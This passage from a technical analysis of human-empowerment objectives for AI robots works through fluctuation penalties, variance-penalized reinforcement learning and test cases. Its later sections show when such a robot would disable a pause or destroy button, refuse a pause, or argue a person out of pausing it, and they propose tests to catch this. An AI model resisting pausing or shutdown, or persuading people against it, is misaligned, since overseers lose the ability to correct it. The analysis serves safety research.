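This also removes a way to distort the measure, since a designer who lists one kind of goal in many variations inflates its weight.

### A bus network with three states

Suppose a town can rebuild its bus network. The regular network takes Nadia to 12 places. Rebuilding closes it for one period, and afterwards it takes her to 28. The robot must accept or decline the money for rebuilding now, and the offer won't return. The town is therefore in one of three states: regular, closed or rebuilt. Once the robot decides, the regular and rebuilt states are permanent.

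To keep the arithmetic short, Nadia is the only person, she starts every period at home, and a bus gets her to her destination by the next period. Both discount factors are 0.5, ζ is 2 and ξ is 1. Her possible goals are to be at home or at any one of the 28 places. A state that lasts for ever satisfies W = reward + 0.5 × W, so its value is twice its reward. (Letting the last states continue for ever also removes the advantage that the formula otherwise gives to courses that end early.)

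| State | C for each place she can get to | Options | Bits | Value, η = 1 | Value, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt | 0.5, for 28 places | 1 + 28 × 0.25 = 8 | 3 | 2 × −0.125 = −0.250 | 2 × −0.016 = −0.031 |
| Closed | 0.25, for 28 places | 1 + 28 × 0.0625 = 2.75 | 1.46 | −0.364 + 0.5 × −0.250 = −0.489 | −0.132 + 0.5 × −0.031 = −0.148 |
| Regular | 0.5, for 12 places | 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4 | 2 | 2 × −0.250 = −0.500 | 2 × −0.063 = −0.125 |

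Accepting leads to the closed state and declining leads to the regular one. At η = 1 accepting is better, with a steady equivalent of 2.03 bits compared with 2 for declining. At η = 2 the steady equivalent of accepting falls to 1.88 bits, and declining is better. The better choice switches at an η of about 1.19.

The result depends at least as much on γ_h. If γ_h were 0.9, Nadia would have 19.4 options while the network was closed and 10.7 on the regular network, because C already includes the trips she will take after the rebuilding. Measured power would never fall, so no value of η would make the robot decline.

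Because of step 1, the robot often takes the worse action. With β_r at 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's learning experiment, it accepts with a probability of 53 percent at η = 1 and 30 percent at η = 2. Changing η also changes how consistently the robot picks the better action. If one action leads to one more bit of steady power than another, the odds in its favour are 2^(β_r × η), which is 32 to 1 at η = 1 and 1,024 to 1 at η = 2. A comparison of two values of η should therefore hold β_r × η constant, so that more consistent choices aren't mistaken for a stronger dislike of fluctuation.

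### When people's power depends on the robot's plan

Suppose the town renewed the offer every period, with η at 1. If the robot is sure to accept next period, Nadia can already count on reaching the other 16 places eventually. Her C for each is 0.125, which raises her options on the regular network from 4 to 4.25. Waiting one period then has a value of −0.480, better than the −0.489 for accepting now. But if the robot will never accept, waiting has a value of −0.5, so accepting now is better. Neither "always accept" nor "always decline" is stable, because the robot's plan changes the power that the plan is supposed to increase.

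Backward induction avoids this by starting from a final period and working out the robot's later conduct before its earlier conduct. Worlds that can return to the same state have no such starting point. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour has a similar problem. They give an example with one person, two states and one goal, in which the equations for the person's behaviour have one, two or three solutions depending on how rational the person is. They conjecture that a program could select one solution by starting with a very irrational person and gradually raising the rationality parameter, but they acknowledge that their own example casts doubt on this.

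### Formulas that need a memory

Most alternatives to the ρ = 1 formula require a larger world state, because the robot must also know something about the past.

| Choice | What each state must also record |
|---|---|
| ρ = 1, with any η | Nothing |
| Extra penalty below a floor | Nothing |
| ρ other than 1 | Running total of past shortfalls |
| Charge on every change, or on falls | Power in the previous period |
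| Charge on the distance below a past peak | Highest power so far |
| Epstein–Zin recursion | Nothing, but the update is no longer linear |
| Time-first aggregation, ξ = 1 | Nothing |
| Time-first aggregation, any other ξ | Running total for each person |

When ρ is not 1, the robot carries the total of past shortfalls forward, dividing it by γ_r each period to keep it on the same scale as future ones. For example, if it carries forward Nadia's shortfall of ½ from her first period, it no longer switches from the toss for 1 or 3 bits to a certain 1.5. For this, the programmer splits each state into copies, one for each level of the total, so 100 levels require 100 times as many states. C must be recomputed for each copy, because a robot that acts on the past gives people different power in otherwise identical situations.

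A penalty on changes also needs one extra number, but time-first aggregation needs one for each person. With 10 levels for each of 20 people, every state splits into 10²⁰ copies. The exception is when ξ = 1, ρ = 1 and everyone has the same discount factor. The time-first formula then adds up everyone's shortfalls in each period, so it is identical to a people-first formula whose ξ equals the time-first η and whose η is 1.

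Chance makes time-first aggregation harder still, because the formula averages over chance for each person before it compares people. Suppose ξ is 2, η is 1, and the robot tosses a coin to decide whether Sam or Tess gets 2 bits while the other gets 1. Before the toss, this is better than giving Sam the 2 bits outright. Once the coin has landed in Sam's favour, giving him the 2 bits is again worse than tossing, so the robot would rather toss again. To avoid this, the robot would have to remember that Tess had a chance of getting the 2 bits, as well as everyone's past shortfalls.

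The Epstein–Zin recursion needs no record of the past, but it applies a nonlinear function to the *average* value of the next state. An agent that learns from experience sees only one next state at a time, and applying the function to each value before averaging gives the wrong result. The agent therefore has to keep a separate running estimate of the average.

The value of η also affects how much computation is needed. At η = 1 the reward is a sum over people, so a designer can compute it for separate groups and add the results. For other values, Heitzig and Potham propose an approximation for several robots that each look after their own group and rarely interact. They expect its error to grow at worst in proportion to the number of groups raised to the power η − 1. For 100 groups, that factor is 1.6 at η = 1.1 and 100 at η = 2. They take this as a reason to keep η small.

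### The gridworld experiment

In large worlds nobody can work backwards through every state, so the robot has to learn from simulated experience. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 algorithm first learns how the person would act for each possible goal. The simulated person is cautious and expects the worst action that the robot has not ruled out by a commitment. The algorithm then holds this model of the person fixed and trains the robot.

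During the second phase, the algorithm samples one goal at a time, raises C for that goal to the power ζ, multiplies by the number of goals, and averages the results to estimate the person's number of options. It applies the curve containing η only after averaging. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less certain about the second, because the robot's policy affects people's power, which determines the robot's reward.

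They tested the algorithm in the small grid with a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal. The robot and the person each learned a table with one value for each state and action, instead of a neural network.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| η, ξ and ζ | 1.1, 1 and 2 |
| γ_h and γ_r | 0.99 each |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Final β_r | 5 |
| Chance that the person's goal changes at each step | 1 percent |
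| Independent training runs | 5, with different random seeds |

To speed up training, Heitzig and Potham gave the simulated person extra reward for moving closer to the current goal, a technique that does not change the best policy for a single agent. They also gave both agents bonuses for exploring. Some starting values differ between the paper and its supplement. For example, β_r starts at 1 in the main text and at 0.1 in the supplement, and rises to 5 in both.

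In all five runs, the robot learned the same helpful sequence with the key and the door. It learned each step without a reward for the key or the door because the person's measured power rose most from actions that opened up areas the person could not reach before.

Heitzig and Potham never varied η, so the experiment provides no evidence about it. The task is also poorly suited to studying η, because opening the door sooner gives the person at least as much power in every later period, so a robot that adds up bits with no penalty should learn the same behaviour. Heitzig and Potham plan another paper on estimating their measures in worlds too large for backward induction, and they expect the recursions for C and, at ρ = 1, for long-run power to make this easier.

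### Reward volatility and return variance

Reinforcement learning researchers have varied the strength of a penalty on unevenness in money rather than power. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) distinguish two quantities a trader might want to keep low. Return variance measures how much the total discounted reward differs from one run to another. Reward volatility measures how far the rewards of individual steps are from their overall average, with later steps weighted less.

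With bits of power as the reward, Omar's certain alternation between 1 and 3 bits has a return variance of zero, because his total is the same every time, and a volatility of about 1. Priya's single toss also has a volatility of 1, but her return variance is as large as it can be for that volatility. Bisi and colleagues prove that

return variance ≤ volatility / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Priya's case meets this limit exactly. The inequality holds because volatility is the sum of the variance within courses and the variance between them, and return variance reflects only the second. Multiplying the return variance by (1 − γ)² and subtracting it from the volatility leaves the fluctuation alone.

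An agent that keeps volatility low therefore also limits return variance, but low return variance doesn't guarantee low volatility. Bisi and colleagues show this with a small world that has no randomness. Repeating one action gives small gains and losses that cancel out, and repeating another gives gains and losses ten times as large that also cancel out. The second action has 100 times the volatility of the first, but the return variance is zero for both. If the second action gains even slightly more in total, an agent that penalizes return variance always chooses it. An agent that penalizes volatility may choose the first, depending on the strength of the penalty, λ (lambda).

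Return variance is thus the wrong quantity for a designer who wants to penalize fluctuation, because Omar's swings don't affect it. Volatility increases with his swings, but it penalizes Priya's gamble just as much, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does at ρ = 1.

Volatility is also easier to train on because it satisfies a linear Bellman equation, in which each step contributes the squared difference between its reward and the average reward. But the average depends on the agent's policy, so an unbiased estimate needs three separate batches of experience. Bisi and colleagues use one batch and accept the resulting error, which shrinks as the batch grows.

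They tested two algorithms built this way. In a simulated portfolio, an agent divided money between a safe asset and one that paid a changing interest rate and could default. The simpler algorithm reduced return variance about as well as an earlier method designed to do so, and it reduced volatility more than that method did. In the second test, agents traded the S&P 500 index on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019, over 50-day episodes with a fee for every change of position. The more advanced algorithm, TRVO, limits how much each update can change the policy. Across the range of penalties, it gave a better combination of return and volatility than a standard algorithm trained on transformed rewards.

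That transformed reward replaces each step's reward R with (1 − e^(−cR))/c. If R is power in bits and c is 0.69 × η, it ranks courses exactly as −2^(−ηP) does. Heitzig and Potham's penalty has therefore in effect been tried with money as the reward, and it did worse than the method it was compared with. When Bisi and colleagues raised c too far, training became unstable, and they could not find the setting with the strongest aversion to risk. They suggest that negative rewards may be the cause, since the exponential grows quickly for large losses.

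The problem may be milder for power. For one person, the reward stays between −1 and 0 because their power cannot fall below zero bits. For a population, the reward can be far more negative. If 1,000 people all have 0 bits, it is −1,000 at η = 1 and −1,000,000 at η = 2, so a large η could still make training unstable.

### Mean-variance policy iteration

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around the average that moves with the policy. They use the same objective, average reward minus λ times volatility, and alternate two steps:

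1. Measure the average reward under the current policy and call it y.
2. Hold y fixed and train an ordinary agent on the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

Apart from a constant, the reward in step 2 is r − λ(r − y)², which penalizes the squared distance between each period's value r and a fixed target y. With a target of 2 bits and λ at 0.35, periods at 1, 2 and 3 bits score 0.65, 2 and 2.65. Because the target stays fixed during training, a designer can use any standard algorithm for step 2, including those that learn from stored experience. The same method works for *long-run variance*, which weights all periods equally instead of discounting later ones.

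Zhang and colleagues prove that no round of the two steps makes the objective worse. They built one version on TD3, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and report that it outperformed ordinary TD3 and several earlier mean-variance methods on a risk-adjusted score. They also argue that volatility is easier to optimize than return variance, because methods that optimize return variance must square the total reward of a whole run, which makes their updates very noisy.

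A method that never makes things worse can still get stuck, and here that could leave a person with far less power than the robot could give them. Suppose a person has a steady 2 bits and the robot could raise this permanently to 5. The objective itself ranks the change far higher, since a steady 5 has no volatility. But the target is still 2, so each period at 5 bits scores 5 − 0.35 × 9 = 1.85, less than the 2 for leaving the person where they are. The robot therefore does nothing, and the next round sets the target at 2 again. With λ at 0.35, the robot would refuse any permanent gain of more than 1/λ, or about 2.9 bits, unless it could get there in smaller steps. Heitzig and Potham's reward has no target, and a period at 5 bits always scores higher than a period at 2.

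## How the penalty can misfire and how to test for it

Zhang and colleagues' training method can leave a person with 2 bits of power when 5 are available, and a different training method would fix this. Other failures come from the formulas themselves and would occur even with a perfectly trained agent. Most of these can be found without training an agent, by doing a calculation with a few periods.

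### Cutting peaks

Suppose a person has 2 bits of power in each of three periods, and the robot could raise the last one to 4 without making anyone worse off. An objective that subtracts the variance from the average gives 2, 2, 2 a score of 2. The sequence 2, 2, 4 has an average of 2.67 and a variance of 0.89, so it scores 1.78. The robot would therefore withhold the gain or, if it can pass on part of it, pass on only 0.75 of the two extra bits, because 2, 2, 2.75 scores 2.13.

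This failure occurs when the coefficient on the variance is 1. At 0.35, the value that matches η = 1 for small swings, the sequence 2, 2, 4 scores 2.36 and the objective looks sound. With that coefficient, the failure returns once the last period is more than about 4.3 bits above the others, so a test with smaller peaks would miss it.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) gives the same example with money. Three equally likely payoffs of −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 have a higher ratio of average to standard deviation than −0.3, 0.6 and 2.4. An investor who holds the second set can improve the ratio by giving away 0.9 of the 2.4 in the best case. The equivalent sign in an AI system is that it discards or withholds options when offering them would have no downside.

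Their remedy is to score each prospect after discarding whatever amount raises the score most. The course 2, 2, 4 then scores 2.13, as if its peak were 2.75, and ranks above 2, 2, 2. But *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out that this repair can still give two prospects the same score when one is better in some cases and worse in none. Here 2, 2, 2.75 scores the same as 2, 2, 4 and 2, 2, 9, so the robot no longer blocks the larger gains but has no reason to raise the peak above 2.75.

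Heitzig and Potham's formula has no such ties, because their condition T2 requires every increase to count. At η = 1 the three courses have steady equivalents of 2.21, 2.42 and 2.58 bits. The drawback is that large gains add little to the steady equivalent. Going from 4 bits to 9 in the last period adds only 0.16 bits, so a small loss elsewhere would outweigh it.

### Blocking growth and risky options

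Nadia has 2 bits and could take a course that lowers her to 1 bit for one period and raises her to 3 bits afterwards. If an objective adds up bits, the course scores higher than staying at 2 bits once she has more than one period at 3 bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula without discounting, it scores higher only after more than 2^η periods at 3 bits. That is 2 periods at η = 1, 4 at η = 2 and 16 at η = 4, the value that the corrected estimates for all households imply. With η at 4 and γ_r at 0.9, no number of later periods is enough, because together they weigh at most 9 times as much as the period of study, and they would need to weigh more than 16 times as much.

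The measure of power reduces this problem somewhat, since C already includes some of what she will be able to do after the course. A sign of the problem is that two copies of the agent, one with the penalty and one without, make different choices about whether to help her enrol.

A risk of a drop in power can have the same effect as a certain drop. In an extreme case from Heitzig and Potham, the robot can give a person a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. The person has 100 options without the pill, at most one more while holding it, and only one in the coma. With γ_r at 0.99 and η at 1, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per period. At η = 2, the limit is one in 50 million. If the objective added up bits instead, the limit would be about one in 46,000.

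Few people would want the robot to be more generous with this pill. But the calculation doesn't depend on why the person might take it, so it applies equally to emigrating, leaving a secure job, or any other irreversible step the person may want to take.

Raising a penalty in steps can show when it has become too strong. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes such a sweep with ordinary rewards in a small simulated world that contains a frozen region. At a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the variance of the agent's total reward fell from about 3,000 to about 500, and the average reward hardly changed. At 0.3 the variance fell further, but the average also dropped slightly because the agent avoided the frozen region too much. The same sweep with power in place of reward would show where people start to lose average power, but not whether they wanted to enter the region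 that the agent kept them out of.

The easiest remedy is to set η low, but that also weakens the protection of people's worst periods. Penalizing only drops that the person could not have avoided is more exact, but the designer must then give up momentism and decide, for every drop, whether the person really had a choice.

### Records that stop

Because of condition T4, Heitzig and Potham's sum gives higher scores to records that stop early. With η at 1 and no discounting, a record of two periods at 2 bits each scores 1, while a record of three such periods scores 0.42.

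With discounting, the problem can become severe. If γ_r is 0.9 and a person keeps 2 bits forever, the shortfalls add up to 2.5. If the robot can bring about an end state in which the person has 0 bits, the sum from that state on is 1. A robot minimizing this sum would therefore bring about the end state, taking away the person's last choice, rather than let them keep four options forever.

Counting the periods after a record stops as zero power reverses the ranking. Over three periods, a record that stops after two becomes 2, 2, 0, which has a value of −0.58, compared with 0.42 for 2, 2, 2. In the example with γ_r at 0.9, the end state's reward now adds up to 10 instead of 1, so the robot leaves the person alone. To make this change, the designer only has to divide the reward of each end state by 1 − γ_r.

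The zero must apply to each person, not to the aggregate P. When 1,000 people have 2 bits each, P is about −8, so setting P to 0 after the end would count as a large improvement. The zero is also wrong for somebody who has only left the system's reach. If Omar cancels a service and the objective enters him at 0 bits from then on, the robot has a strong incentive to stop him from cancelling. The designer should instead estimate the power he will have elsewhere and enter that.

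Researchers who train agents to imitate experts have met the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020) reports that many implementations wrongly give end states a value of zero, so agents with negative rewards learn to end episodes early and agents with positive rewards learn to prolong them as long as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in small simulated worlds. With positive rewards, the agents always ran to the time limit and failed to learn the task. In a world with several ways to end an episode, negative rewards produced shorter episodes and fewer successes than neutral ones. Heitzig and Potham's reward is always negative, so the error to watch for is ending episodes early.

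*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses this by adding a state that the agent enters after the task ends and never leaves, and giving that state its own reward. Using a formula for the sum of all remaining rewards would avoid the extra steps, but it was much less stable in training. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that adding the state turns a task with an end into one without, and that programmers have to add the extra states to every environment.

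*DERAIL* also includes a test that is easy to adapt to power. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. A designer can set the person's power to 2 bits in the first two states and 0 bits in the third. An agent that ever learns to move to the third state has the fault.

### When people pause the AI

If an AI system helps people, pausing it lowers their power for a while, and a penalty on fluctuation makes that drop count for more. Heitzig and Potham examine this in Proposition 10 of their 2026 paper. In their model, one person can attain various goals with or without a robot's help. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one bit, because it lets the person choose whether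 the robot runs or whether it exists. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

According to the proposition, for most values the robot will disable the destroy button and keep the pause button, unless p, q or y − x is too large. The proof appears to contain a slip that affects these limits. In Heitzig and Potham's main equation, a person with I bits adds a shortfall of 2^(−ηI) when ξ is 1. The proof instead uses I^(−η), which was correct in the 2025 version of the example, where x and y counted options. In the 2026 version, they count bits.

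The corrected condition takes only a few lines. Write d for y − x, the number of bits that the robot's help is worth.

1. With the pause button disabled, the person has y bits in every period, and the shortfall is 2^(−ηy).
2. With the button enabled, the person has y + 1 bits while the robot is active. The shortfall is 2^(−η) times the one in step 1.
3. While the robot is paused the person has y − d + 1 bits, so the shortfall is 2^(ηd) times the one in step 2.
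4. The robot is active in the first period and paused in each later one with probability p. Later periods carry a share γ_r of the total weight, so paused periods carry γ_r × p.
5. The robot therefore keeps the button if (1 − γ_r p) + γ_r p × 2^(ηd) is less than 2^η.

Rearranging gives

γ_r p < (2^η − 1) / (2^(ηd) − 1).

The weights in step 4 match the paper's solution, so only the shortfalls differ. The table gives the largest value of γ_r p at which the robot keeps the button.

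| η | Help worth 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

If the robot's help is worth one bit or less, keeping the pause button is always worthwhile. Above one bit, a stronger penalty makes the robot less willing to be paused, and the effect grows quickly with the value of its help. The first row shows the result for an objective that adds up bits. It is also the approximate condition in Heitzig and Potham's proof when x and y are large, γ_r p d < 1, which doesn't contain η. In their numerical example, with y at 100 and x at 90, the robot keeps the button if p is below about 1/11. With the shortfalls in bits and η at 1, the limit is about 1/1,000.

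The conclusion about the destroy button still holds. With η = 1, γ_r = 0.99, d = 2 and p = 0.1, the robot leaves the button enabled only if q is below about 1 in 1,000 per period.

The proof also assumes that the robot's chance of being paused next period is p whether or not it is paused now, which makes pauses short. A button that stays pressed until someone releases it seems more natural. If the person presses and releases it with the same probability p, the limits on p fall to about 0.024, 0.010 and 0.003 for η = 0.5, 1 and 2, with γ_r = 0.99 and d = 2. Rare presses then do little to limit the robot's losses, since one press may stop it from helping for many periods.

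The button adds to measured power only if the designer's list of possible goals includes the robot's being paused. Otherwise, the robot disables the button whenever p is above zero and the robot's help has any value. Anyone testing such a system should first check that the list includes this goal.

The same condition applies to leave that a person chooses. Suppose Nadia can go to a silent retreat whenever she likes. Having this option adds one bit to her power, but her power is 5 bits lower while she is away. With η at 1, the robot would keep the retreat open to her only if she spent less than about 3 percent of her time there, or about 12 days a year.

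### What could protect the pause button

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may sometimes refuse a pause. They add that it would do so only when refusing increases human power as their objective measures it, so it isn't clear that the refusal is undesirable. This assumes that the measure is right. People want a pause button largely for cases in which the AI system's model or objective is wrong, and in those cases the robot's calculation that refusing increases human power is in doubt.

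A designer could decide not to count interruptions that people cause themselves. The designer would calculate the person's power during a pause as if the robot were still active, which removes the drop, so the robot always keeps the button. But the robot also loses any reason to make pauses safe, for example by handing over unfinished work or arranging a substitute. It might even encourage pauses at bad moments. If an electricity outage is about to reduce Omar's power by 2 bits, the robot scores better if he presses the button first, because the loss then doesn't count. The rule is also hard to apply with many people, since one person may press the button and a thousand others lose the help.

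A fixed right to pause is simpler. The designer leaves "disable the pause button" out of the robot's possible actions, so the robot can't choose it. But the robot still gains just as much from avoiding a pause by other means. With η at 1, d at 2 and p at 0.1, talking the person out of ever pressing the button is worth about 0.38 bits per period, compared with 0.20 without the penalty. Testers can check what the system tells people about pausing and whether they know the button exists. The right also has a drawback when somebody presses the button while others depend on the robot, so a designer may want a short delay for a safe handover.

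In Appendix D of the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose two ways to model the robot's own failure. The milder one, a small chance in each period that the robot stops working, is meant to keep people from depending on it too much. It should help indirectly, since a robot that prepares people to manage without it lowers d, but it doesn't otherwise make the button more attractive. If δ is the chance of permanent failure per period, the only change to the condition above is that γ_r becomes γ_r (1 − δ).

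The stronger version includes a small chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupted and works to minimize people's power, which gives the robot a reason to keep the pause button. Suppose the person has 5 bits of power with the robot's help and 3 without it, and a corrupted robot would keep them at 0 forever unless they could pause it. With η at 1 and γ_r at 0.99, a corruption rate of about 1 in 3,000 per period is enough for the robot to keep the button however often the person presses it.

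That figure assumes the button still works on a corrupted robot. If the corrupted robot can disable the button, most of the benefit disappears, so the robot would have to give up control of the button before it is corrupted. The corruption rate is also a guess, and a designer who sets it too high gives the robot a reason to do very little.

The recipe in the appendix needs a correction before it can have this effect. Heitzig and Potham compute the value of a corrupted future by reversing the sign of P and then the sign of L. But L depends on the total weight of later periods as well as on people's power, and reversing its sign replaces that weight with its reciprocal. If a person has 0 bits forever and γ_r is 0.99, the corrupted future should contribute −100 to the robot's value, but the recipe makes it −0.01, which is too small to influence the decision about the button. Multiplying the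 sum by 1 − γ_r before taking the logarithm fixes this for steady courses. The method also requires ρ to be 1, as the appendix notes.

### Six courses for a test

A designer can check a formula against the following courses in a few minutes. Each lasts six periods and concerns one person.

- **Steady:** 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2
- **Peak:** 2, 2, 6, 2, 2, 2
- **Study:** 2, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3
- **Collapse:** 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 3
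- **Pause:** 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3, which is the steady course with a working pause button and one pause, when the robot's help is worth 2 bits
- **Ended:** 2, 2, 2, followed by nothing, entered as 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0

The table gives steady equivalents without discounting. The coefficients are 0.35 on the variance, 0.25 per bit of change and 0.5 per bit of fall. The last column also subtracts one bit for each bit below a floor of 1.5 bits.

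| Course | η = 1 | η = 4 | Variance | Every change | Falls only | Shortfall below floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Peak | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Study | 2.26 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Collapse | 1.88 | 0.65 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pause | 2.42 | 1.64 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| Ended | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

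The peak should rank above the steady course because it is at least as good in every period, and only the variance penalty fails this test. The study course and the pause should also rank above the steady course if the person chose them, but at η = 4 both rank below it. Where the collapse should rank depends on the designer's aim. It has the same average as the study course, and η = 1 is the only column that ranks the study course above the steady course and the collapse below it. A designer who chose the penalty to protect people's worst periods would want that ranking, while one who worries mainly about frequent change might accept the others.

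The ended course comes last in every column only because of the added zeros. If only the three recorded periods count, it ties with the steady course in the formulas that average over periods and beats the steady course in Heitzig and Potham's unaveraged sum, 0.42 to −0.58. A designer whose objective covers several people should also test a case in which two people take turns holding power, since a formula that aggregates across people first can't distinguish them from two who never swap.

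These courses test the formula, but an agent trained on it needs separate tests. The three-state world shows whether the agent ends records early. A small world with a pause button that the agent can disable shows whether its choices change near the limits in the table. A version in which the agent can only talk to the person shows whether it argues against pausing. Each test should run with the penalty on and off, and at several strengths, with β_r × η held constant.
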